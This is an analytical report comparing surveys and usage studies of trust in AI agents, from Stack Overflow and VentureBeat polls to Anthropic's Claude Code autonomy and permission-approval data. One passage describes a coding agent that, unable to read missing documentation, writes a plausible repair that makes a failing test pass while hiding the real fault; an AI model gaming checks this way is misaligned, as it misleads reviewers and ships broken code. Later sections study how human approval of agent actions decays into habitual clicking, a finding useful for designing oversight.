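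The survey offers some indirect evidence on statement D, that weak governance explains the fall in trust. The institute asked 897 respondents who had rated their trust at 4 or below to choose the three things that would most increase it. Demonstrated accuracy and reliability came first (52%), followed by explanations of agents' decisions and actions (45%), then security, governance and compliance (42%), and human oversight with the power to intervene (36%). Clear organisational guidelines for using AI came last of the nine options (20%). Governance evidently matters to these executives, but more of them wanted proof that agents work. They were predicting their own attitudes, and nobody has checked whether trust rose where organisations made these improvements. Capgemini also sells services for building and controlling agents, so it benefits if executives see trust as a problem they can fix.

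Capgemini seems not to have repeated the trust question since. Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of AI* (2025), published in September, reports that nearly six in ten organisations planned to treat AI as a team member or as a supervisor of other AI within 12 months, compared with 44% that already did. These plans don't show whether trust kept falling. The most quoted figure for trust in autonomous agents therefore still dates from April 2025, when the institute's examples of agents included OpenAI's Operator, the coding agent Devin and the general-purpose agent Manus.

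## Developers' trust in AI output: Stack Overflow's surveys from 2023 to 2026

Software developers use AI tools themselves, whereas most of the executives in Capgemini's surveys were judging software that other people would use. The best-known figures on developers' trust come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The company has included AI in its annual survey since 2023, but it put the trust question to a wider group of people in 2025 and replaced the question in 2026. These changes may have contributed to the results, which seem to show trust dropping sharply in 2025 and more than recovering in 2026.

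The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey*, *Developer Survey 2025* and *Developer Survey 2026*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the whole survey | – | about 65,000 | about 49,000 | 30,903 |
| Answers to the trust question | – | 37,302 | 33,244 | 14,304 |
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | New question |
| Favourable towards using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
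| Trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust the accuracy of their output | – | 31% | 46% | New question |

Developers' use of AI tools rose every year up to 2025. There is no directly comparable figure for 2026 because Stack Overflow replaced its yes-or-no question with one asking respondents to tick the kinds of AI tool they used at work (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Use probably kept growing, since 80% of respondents in 2026 reported using AI for at least an hour a day.

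### Why trust fell in 2025

Stack Overflow announced the 2025 results in a press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The "all time" in the title covered three years. In The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Diving into the results of the 2025 Developer Survey* (2025), the company's senior analyst, Erin Yepis, said that the trust question had been the same throughout, and its wording was indeed stable. Respondents rated how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust".

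However, the group answering the trust question changed. In 2023 they were developers who used AI tools or planned to. In 2024 they seem to have been only current users, since the question got 37,302 answers and about 37,600 respondents said they used AI. In 2025 nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust, including the 21.5% who did not use AI. People who avoid AI tools presumably trust them less, so including them would lower the measured level of trust even if no user had changed their mind.

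The size of this effect can be estimated from trust at different frequencies of use. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so together they contributed about 28.4 of the 32.7 percentage points of trust:

47.1 × 49% + 17.7 × 30% ≈ 28.4

The other 4.3 points came from occasional users (13.7% of respondents) and non-users (21.5%). If both groups trusted AI at the same rate, that rate was about 12%, and 38% of all users trusted AI. If no non-users trusted it, 42% of users did. Trust among users therefore probably fell from 43% to between 38% and 42%, at most half of the ten-point headline fall.

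Some of what remains may also come from a change in who was using AI. Developers who started using it between 2024 and 2025 had waited longer than earlier users, and many may have started reluctantly or because an employer told them to.

The distrust figure is harder to adjust for non-users. If every non-user distrusted AI in 2025, distrust among users was 31%, the same as in 2024. If three-quarters of non-users did, it was 38%. Distrust among users therefore likely rose, but probably by less than the full 15 points.

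The fall in favourable views from 72% to 60% may be almost entirely due to the same change. In 2024 Stack Overflow seems to have asked only people who used AI or planned to, but in 2025 it asked everyone, including the 16.2% of respondents who had no plans to use AI. If one in ten of that group was favourable, the favourable share among everyone else was 69%, and if none was, it was 71%.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) instead says developers' initial enthusiasm gave way to "pragmatic evaluation". It misidentifies the change in the survey, reporting that the company introduced a neutral answer to the trust question in 2025. The 2024 results already include 26.6% who neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and Stack Overflow's *Your developers need smarter AI tools* gives the same figure, rounded to 27%.

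The company's other explanation for the fall is frustration with the tools. In 2025, 66% of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. These are good reasons for caution, but the company first asked about frustrations that year, so the answers can't show that the problem had grown.

### Who takes part

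Respondents are not a random sample of developers. Waters (2026) points out in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, which favours people who visit the site often. These may be the people who most value answers from other humans. The number of responses has also fallen by more than half in two years, and those who still take part may differ from those who stopped.

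The mix of countries also affects the overall trust figure. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If five in every hundred respondents had been in Germany instead of India, overall trust would have been nearly two percentage points lower.

Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to programming knowledge that people have checked, and AI chatbots now answer many of the questions that used to bring visitors to its site. In the 2025 press release, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, followed the figures on distrust by arguing for a "trusted human intelligence layer". This interest may explain why the headline was about trust, but it is no reason to doubt the survey answers, which the company publishes in detail.

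### From 31% to 87%

In October 2026 Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". It credited developers with finding better ways to use their tools. But it had replaced the old scale, which measured how much people trusted AI, with a list of circumstances in which they might trust it.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
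|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it". The same table also gives less favourable figures: under 7% of developers trust AI with important decisions, and 23% trust it for many tasks. All three figures are accurate, but the company's own summary is less so. It says that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", which merges two separate answers, and the one those 48% chose doesn't mention risk.

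Almost half of respondents chose the answer about verification, which may not express trust at all. Trust in Lee and See's sense involves uncertainty, and checking the output removes much of that uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks an AI tool gets a third of its code wrong, but she can test each piece in a few seconds. She might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and could, with the same opinion, choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Stack Overflow would then count her among the 87%.

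The new list also has no neutral answer, and its only negative answer is fairly strong. An equally generous count of the 2025 answers, which treats everyone who did not "highly distrust" AI as having some trust in it, gives 80%.

The question also changed. It no longer mentions accuracy, and it asks about "AI tools or AI agents" together. The results include almost no non-users. Only 74 people chose the answer that covers them, whereas in 2025 more than a fifth of those who answered the trust question did not use AI. In a smaller survey by the company in April 2026, 21% of respondents used neither agents nor other AI tools. If people like them had made up 21% of the October results and none had expressed trust, the share expressing trust would have been about 69% instead of 87%.

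Trust may have risen considerably in 2026, because the tools improved a great deal over the year, but there is no way to tell from these two questions. The strict reading is no more comparable with 2025 than the generous one, because Stack Overflow didn't ask developers in 2025 whether they trusted AI with important decisions.

The question about favourable views changed less, and the company reports that "increased favor" came with increased use. The rise from 60% to 62% may hide a fall, however. About as many people answered this question in 2026 as answered the one on trust, so they were probably nearly all users too. It would therefore be fairer to compare the 62% with the 69% to 71% estimated above for people who used AI or planned to in 2025. The labels also changed slightly, from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", so I would not treat the difference as firm evidence of a decline.

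### Five versions of the 2025 figure

The 31% that the company used as its baseline is one of several figures it has given for trust in 2025:

- 33% in the survey results
- 32% from Yepis on the podcast
- 31% in the 2026 results
- "about 30 percent" from Chandrasekar, in an interview for McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*
- 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025)

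The correct figure for all respondents is 33%, made up of 3.1% who highly trusted AI's accuracy and 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. The company does not explain the other figures, but some match parts of the same results. Trust was 32% among professional developers and 31% among those with more than ten years' experience. The 29% could be the 29.6% who somewhat trusted AI, with the decimal cut off. The 31% could also be a mix-up with the share of respondents who used AI agents that year, which was 31% too.

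The baseline for earlier years also varies. The company's article gives 40%, while Yepis recalled 43% to 45%. These discrepancies hardly change the size of the fall in 2025, which is between 10 and 13 points in every version, but they show the risk of quoting the figures second-hand. Waters, for example, gives both 29% and 33% for the same year without noting the difference.

### Trust among frequent users

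Trust was higher among daily users (49%) than weekly users (30%), which resembles Capgemini's finding that trust was higher at organisations further along with agents. Developers may come to trust AI by using it, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the gap.

People who already trust AI may use it more, as Ryan Donovan, one of the podcast's hosts, said of developers with a favourable view of it. Earlier in the episode, he had noted that use had risen while trust fell, and suggested that people trust AI less the more they use it. Yepis called that a good hypothesis. But both patterns can exist in the same data without use affecting trust, if enthusiasts use AI every day and each year's new users are more sceptical than the last.

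Disappointed users may also cut back, which would raise the level of trust among daily users without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 developers use an AI tool every day and 40 of them trust it. If 20 of the other 60 stop using it daily, 40 of the remaining 80 trust it, so trust among daily users rises from 40% to 50%.

A survey of almost 900 Stack Overflow users in February 2026 found a similar pattern with a different question. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI for both weekly and daily users, but 47% of weekly users named it, compared with 38% of daily users. This survey also compared different people at one time, so it has the same weakness.

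Trust varies much less with experience. In 2025, 34% of developers with one to five years' experience trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 33% of those with five to ten years and 31% of those with more than ten. Stack Overflow attributes experienced developers' caution to their being accountable for the work. A simpler explanation is that they use AI less. About 47% of them used it daily, compared with 56% of early-career developers. If trust depended only on how often people used AI, that difference would put experienced developers about three points below early-career ones, which is the gap Stack Overflow found. Accountability could still be one reason they use it less.

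People learning to code trusted AI output more than professionals did (37% against 32%). The podcast's hosts mistakenly called learners the most distrustful and discussed why. They may have been thinking of the separate question about favourable views, on which learners were less positive.

### What developers say about agents

Most of the evidence above is not about autonomous agents, the subject of Statement B. The trust question covered AI tools in general until 2025, so developers could answer it with a chatbot or autocomplete in mind. The 2026 version combines tools and agents, so answers about one can't be separated from answers about the other.

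The 2025 survey included separate questions about agents, which Stack Overflow defined as software that can operate with "minimal to no direct human intervention". Of those who answered, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information and 81% about security and privacy. There were 28,930 answers, but only about 9,900 respondents used agents, so most of the people who expressed these concerns cannot have been agent users. Waters, however, presents the concerns as those of agent users.

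Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives newer figures, for April 2026, based on 1,100 respondents. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59%, and the share using them daily from 14% to 37%. Over the same period, the share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about security fell from 56% to 44%.

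These falls are too large to be due to chance, and they are evidence against statement B. But they come from a much smaller survey, and wider use of agents could explain part of them if users worry less than non-users. Accuracy and security were still the two most common concerns.

Most respondents also limited agents' autonomy. In the April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. These answers are closer to a measure of reliance than of stated trust, but they are self-reported and may differ from usage logs.

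### Which tasks developers keep from AI

In 2025 Stack Overflow also asked developers which parts of their work they used AI for, or planned to within three to five years. It reported that 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, which means releasing software and watching over it once customers depend on it. That percentage counts only developers who ruled out AI for at least one task. Including everyone who answered for each task, about 30,000 people, gives somewhat lower figures.

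| Task | No plans to use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 16% |
| Writing code | 24% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 30% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 50% |
| Planning projects | 59% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 65% |

Developers resisted AI most where mistakes are hard to catch before they do damage. They can test faulty code and discard it, but a faulty release may reach customers before anyone finds the fault. This is consistent with the 2026 survey, in which 48% said they trust AI when they can easily verify its output.

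The 2026 results show a similar division. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers working with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Even so, the 2026 figure of 20% is higher than in earlier years. In 2024, 4.5% of AI users used AI for deployment and monitoring, and in 2025 about 10% of all respondents used it at least partly for those tasks. The 2026 category is broader, which probably accounts for some of the increase. But use of AI on live systems appears to have grown between 2024 and 2025, while stated trust in its accuracy was falling.

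## Letting agents release software unreviewed: VentureBeat's and Tricentis's surveys

Releasing a change to production means putting it into the version of the software that customers or employees use. Programmers normally write the change on a separate copy, where a mistake affects nobody, and a colleague reviews it before release. In the summer of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked people at companies whether they would let an autonomous agent release a change without that review, relying on automated evaluations alone.

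An automated evaluation is a set of tests that software runs and scores. To check a change to an online shop's checkout page, the tests might place several hundred imaginary orders and compare the totals with the correct ones. When there is no single right answer, as with a reply to a customer, a second AI model often grades the result.

Respondents were asked whether agents may release software unreviewed, so their answers should be closer to reliance than those of Capgemini's executives, who rated a statement about trust. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some unreviewed releases or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

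The 56% is made up of 32% who already allowed unreviewed releases, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still building towards allowing them.

VentureBeat had asked the same question in June for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), but published the results only as shares of all respondents, including those without autonomous agents. The August results are available both that way and as shares of respondents with autonomous agents.

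| Answer | June, all 157 respondents | August, all 140 respondents | August, those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow it in low-risk cases | 34% | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 33% | 20% | 24% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% | 42% |
| Other answers | about 12% | 18% | 2% |

Between June and August, the share building towards unreviewed releases fell by 13 points. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, which is up to about ten points. The share already allowing such releases, which is a closer measure of reliance, fell by seven points, and that could easily be chance.

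It is also not entirely clear what respondents were permitting, because VentureBeat sometimes describes agents that release changes to software and sometimes companies that release changes to their agents. A company that releases a new version of its customer-service agent once it passes the tests might answer yes, even though that agent can't change any code. The term "autonomous agent" is equally vague. In August only 16% of respondents said their organisation deployed none, but in a related June survey, described in VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 71% said that at most a quarter of their deployed "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own.

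The wording of the question can change the answers much more than they changed between July and August. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move into Production* (2026), the cloud consultancy Caylent found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents make changes in production autonomously "under specific conditions". Only 2% said no safeguards would be enough, compared with the 42% in VentureBeat's survey who ruled out unreviewed releases. Caylent's respondents could imagine any conditions, whereas VentureBeat named one, passing automated evaluations. Caylent's list of safeguards includes "security scanning and approval", so some of the 98% may have pictured a person approving the change.

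### Whether the fall from 75% to 56% is real

The August survey had 140 respondents. Leaving out the 16% without autonomous agents gives about 118, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error then gives:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.09

If these 118 people had been chosen at random, the true share would probably be within nine points of 56%, or between 47% and 65%. The July survey was smaller, with 108 respondents according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's news briefing. If 16% of them also had no autonomous agents, about 91 would remain, and the margin around 75% would be nine points too.

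Both months' results could be off, so the margin of error for the difference between them is larger than for either alone, at about 13 points (the square root of 9² + 9²). The 19-point fall and the 22-point rise in the share expecting to keep human approval both exceed that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Plumb calls the rise statistically significant.

A more serious possibility is that the mix of respondents changed. Plumb points out that final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. But the share allowing unreviewed releases or building towards them also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Those shares are based on only about 40 decision-makers with autonomous agents in July and 60 in August, but the 27-point fall is still larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is roughly 16 points.

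The extra decision-makers should have raised the overall figure, because they were more permissive than other respondents in both months. For the totals to be 75% in July and 56% in August, the share among other respondents must have been about 65% and 50%. With July's mix of the two groups, the August total would have been about 55% instead of 56%.

This rules out only one of many possible differences between the samples. VentureBeat's respondents are readers and panel members who chose to take part, and a different group did so each month. The groups may have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents. The margins of error above assume random samples, so they don't cover any of this. Separate samples also can't show that any organisation changed its policy, though Plumb concludes that the results point to a shift "within the surveyed organizations".

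Another result from the same surveys suggests that the samples differed. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. That rise is also too large to be chance, and companies rarely adopt testing software so quickly. It seems more likely that the August survey reached more of OpenAI's customers, or that the question changed. Whatever caused the jump may also have affected the answers about human approval.

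Spending plans hardly changed between July and August. When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% did in August. If a fifth of these companies had just decided to keep people checking releases, more respondents might have chosen human review. But this is a weak test, because each respondent could name only one area, and a company that already has reviewers may not need more.

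If all the "other answers" in June came from organisations without autonomous agents, then 75% of the remaining respondents allowed unreviewed releases or were building towards them, the same share as in July. In that case, August differs from two matching earlier samples. Opinion may have changed that month, or the August sample may have been unusual. Any change came before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, so the essay did not cause it.

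### Using tests without letting them decide

Plumb contrasts the falling willingness to let automated evaluations decide with the rising use of OpenAI's evaluation tools. Even if the rise is genuine, the two are compatible. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, 20 of them are faulty, and the tests catch 15 of the 20. The tests are worth running, because a failed test is a good reason to stop a release and reviewers are spared 15 bad changes. But a pass only means that the tests found no fault, and if the company released the other 85 changes without review, five faulty ones would reach its customers.

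A blog post from the software company Red Hat describes how a faulty change can pass a test. A coding agent has to repair a program that is failing the test. It looks up the documentation, gets an error because the page is missing, and writes a plausible repair anyway. The program now passes, but the repair has only hidden the symptom. A reviewer could see from the record of the agent's steps, but not from the test score, that it never read the documentation.

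Companies that have agents running seem to depend heavily on such reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 74% of those with agents in use relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that, at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or other AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. The June figure was 50%, but VentureBeat calculated it from all respondents, including the 8% whose organisations ran no such tests. Excluding them raises the June figure to about 54%, and the difference between that and 61% could be due to chance.

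The 61% is the share of companies that had at least one failure, not the rate at which AI features fail. A company that released 200 features and had trouble with one counts the same as a company whose only feature failed. The failures range from a wrong answer to a broken workflow, and include those of ordinary chatbots. Still, many respondents had a practical reason to doubt that passing the tests is enough.

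VentureBeat's evidence on whether people trust the tests is weaker. In June, only 5% of respondents said they fully trusted automated evaluation, and VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* described confidence in automated testing as "collapsing". But there was no earlier figure to compare this with, because VentureBeat had rebuilt the survey that month and advised against comparisons with the previous version. In July the share rose to 13%.

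The question encouraged respondents to find fault by asking which limitation most reduced their trust in automated evaluation. The 5% were those who declined to name one. The most common choice, at 29%, was that evaluations match real-world results poorly. Someone who considers the tests very good but hard to explain to a regulator would have been counted in the 95%. Renascence also drops the word "fully" when it reports the July result, which makes it look as if 87% of companies don't trust the tests at all.

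VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that in July, organisations that had suffered a failure trusted automated evaluations less than others did, but were moving faster towards releases without human review. VentureBeat concluded that failures speed up the move to autonomy. A simpler explanation is that companies that use agents for more things have more opportunities to fail, and are also further along in removing reviewers. Either way, the same organisations had low trust in the tests and were willing to rely on them, so it is risky to infer an organisation's trust in tests from its willingness to rely on them, or the reverse.

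### Tricentis: high confidence fell, but most respondents still trust agents

Tricentis, a software-testing company, used larger samples than VentureBeat. Its explanation for falling trust is the clearest example of statement D. Its *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026) found that the share of respondents with high confidence in AI agents making decisions that affect releases fell from 48% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. The research firm Censuswide ran the 2026 survey in April, with 2,501 respondents in six countries from organisations with at least 150 employees. The 14-point fall is about five times the most that chance would usually produce in samples of that size.

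However, the same report finds that 83% of organisations trust agentic AI to make release decisions. The Tricentis (2026) press release includes this figure but not the fall. A year earlier, Tricentis's *Two-Thirds of Global Organizations Significantly at Risk of Software Outage* (2025) reported that nine in ten were confident that AI could make these decisions autonomously.

If the figures come from the same question each year, overall confidence fell by only about seven points, half the 14-point fall in high confidence. The share with moderate confidence would then have risen from about 42% to 49%. Many of the people behind the 14-point fall would have moved from very confident to somewhat confident rather than withdrawn their trust. Welsh, writing for Tricentis, instead summarises the result as fewer organisations trusting AI to make release decisions on its own.

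The two surveys also reached different people. The 2025 survey had 2,750 respondents in ten countries, compared with six countries in 2026. Its list of job titles included general managers and IT practitioners, while the 2026 list included investors. Job titles matter because 81% of chief executives in 2026 had high trust in the AI systems that inform release decisions, compared with 56% of the staff who test and release software. If 20 in every 100 respondents had been staff instead of chief executives, high trust would have been five points lower. A change in the mix of respondents could therefore explain part of the 14-point fall, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. It could also have hidden some of the fall.

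Tricentis gives two explanations for the change in confidence. Welsh blames weak governance, but the report suggests that organisations have become more careful about agents' accuracy and trustworthiness after using them in real work, which sounds much more like doubt about what agents can do. The published results don't include respondents' reasons, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

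Executives trusted AI more than the testing and release staff did, and they were also more likely to consider their business very prepared to govern agents (44% against 23%). This seems to support Welsh, because it is the pattern statement D predicts. But executives were more optimistic about nearly everything in the survey, including whether the company's testing covered its most serious risks, and they may see fewer of the problems. Tricentis also has a commercial interest in statement D, since its report advertises its platform for coordinating agents under human oversight.

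## What users let a coding agent do: Claude Code's usage data

VentureBeat and Tricentis asked people how far they would let agents act alone, but Anthropic can see what its customers do because it runs Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission before most actions by default, though users could let it continue without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users did this in about 20% of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them in over 40%. By this direct measure, experienced users relied on the agent more than new users did, only months after Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had found that developers' trust in AI had fallen.

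### What Anthropic counted

The study covers millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from other companies' products that run on Anthropic's models. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's language model, Claude, classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only totals, which excluded any group of activity that was too small. Some results, such as why a user interrupted, therefore depend on how Claude classified the transcript. Turn length does not, because it is the time from when Claude Code begins work on a user's message until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

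Outsiders have few ways to check any of this, although Anthropic gave external groups, including the AI evaluator METR, access to aggregate usage data in a pilot.

| Measure | What was compared | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions without approval of each action | Users with under 50 sessions and users with about 750 | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users | 5% | about 9% |
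| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |
| Median turn | Several months to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

### Why automatic approval and interruptions can both rise

Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Someone who lets the agent run can object only by stopping it mid-task. More automatic approval should therefore bring more interruptions, even if users object no more often than before. For example, if users interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when letting the agent run, doubling the share of automatic sessions would produce the whole rise:

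80% × 1% + 20% × 21% = 5%

60% × 1% + 40% × 21% = 9%

The 1% and 21% are invented to fit, and the sum assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. In its survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

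But interruptions are a rough measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from people who already had enough help to continue alone. Users also correct the agent without interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%.

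Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer checks elsewhere, and found none. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Users interrupted 9% of turns, and in the other 91% they may have been watching closely or not at all.

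On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may not pause at the right moments.

In other companies' products, too, people seemed less involved when the work was harder. Claude classified 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results, so these figures are weak evidence about agents in finance or medicine.

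### The longest turns

The growth from under 25 to over 45 minutes was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. A user who sends 50 messages a day would see a turn that long about once every 20 days. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more routine work.

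The growth was smooth across releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models were not the only cause. The company suggests that frequent users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a vendor of software analytics, examined Claude Code records from the spring of 2026 and found a similar median turn of about one minute, with a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. But the longest turns in these records did change with a new model. They rose above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

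Agents spent some of that time waiting. One ran for more than three hours because an automated build-and-test process had not finished. Slow tests would therefore lengthen a company's turns regardless of how much its developers trusted the agent.

### Whether experienced users came to trust it

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". However, the chart behind this compares sessions by how many the user had already run, and the mix of users changes along the chart. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The figure for 750 sessions comes only from these very heavy users, while the figure for new users includes everyone who signed up.

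Heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, ten might let it run in 40% of their sessions and go on to use it constantly, while the other 90 let it run in 18% and give up or use it only occasionally. The share would be about 20% among new users and 40% among those who reach 750 sessions, even though no one had changed their habits. Disappointed users may also have dropped out, as they may have among Stack Overflow's daily users.

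Developers seem to differ in how much autonomy they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how much they gave in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities.

Following the heavy users from their first session onwards would remove the problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different question, and found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The nearest evidence on supervision is that interventions by Anthropic staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff appear to have relied more on the agent with good reason, but they work for the company that makes it, and new staff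 could also have changed the average.

Even if the same people did let the agent run without approval more often over time, trust would be only one possible reason. Anthropic points out that Claude Code required approval by default, so some users may have discovered an option they would have wanted on the first day. The product was also changing, so a user's 750th session often ran on a newer version than their first.

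A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per user message on average, so even users who supervise every turn leave it a good deal of discretion.

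Claude Code took about 12 actions per message when the user seemed expert in the task and five when they seemed a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. Experts may delegate more because they can judge the result quickly, not because they trust the agent blindly. Similarly, developers told Stack Overflow they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. But Claude rated expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may let an agent do more before it has to stop.

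### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a much less favourable account of human approval. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. The figure also leaves out sessions without approval requests, and a quarter of sessions already started that way. To find out whether users were reading the requests, someone had to include a dangerous one and see whether users approved it.

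Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, without knowing which part of their behaviour the study was measuring. At some point, the study changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

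This is habitual approval, which is closely related to automation bias. After enough harmless requests, people click "yes" without making a decision. The organisation may still have a record of a person approving every action, even though that person is no longer checking them. Asking for approval more often can therefore weaken oversight.

Independent surveys suggest that the habit is common outside the laboratory. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.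 Most of Anthropic's testers did not reliably notice dangerous requests, however, which weakens the case for skimming the rest.

Reviewing code carefully seems to make little difference to how closely developers check an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

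So people can rely on an agent while worrying about it. In the same survey, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and 64% about agents having excessive permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports from users, found that some allowed every action to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In a usage log, they would appear to be among the most trusting users, although they were mainly tired of the requests. Salerno and colleagues likewise advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

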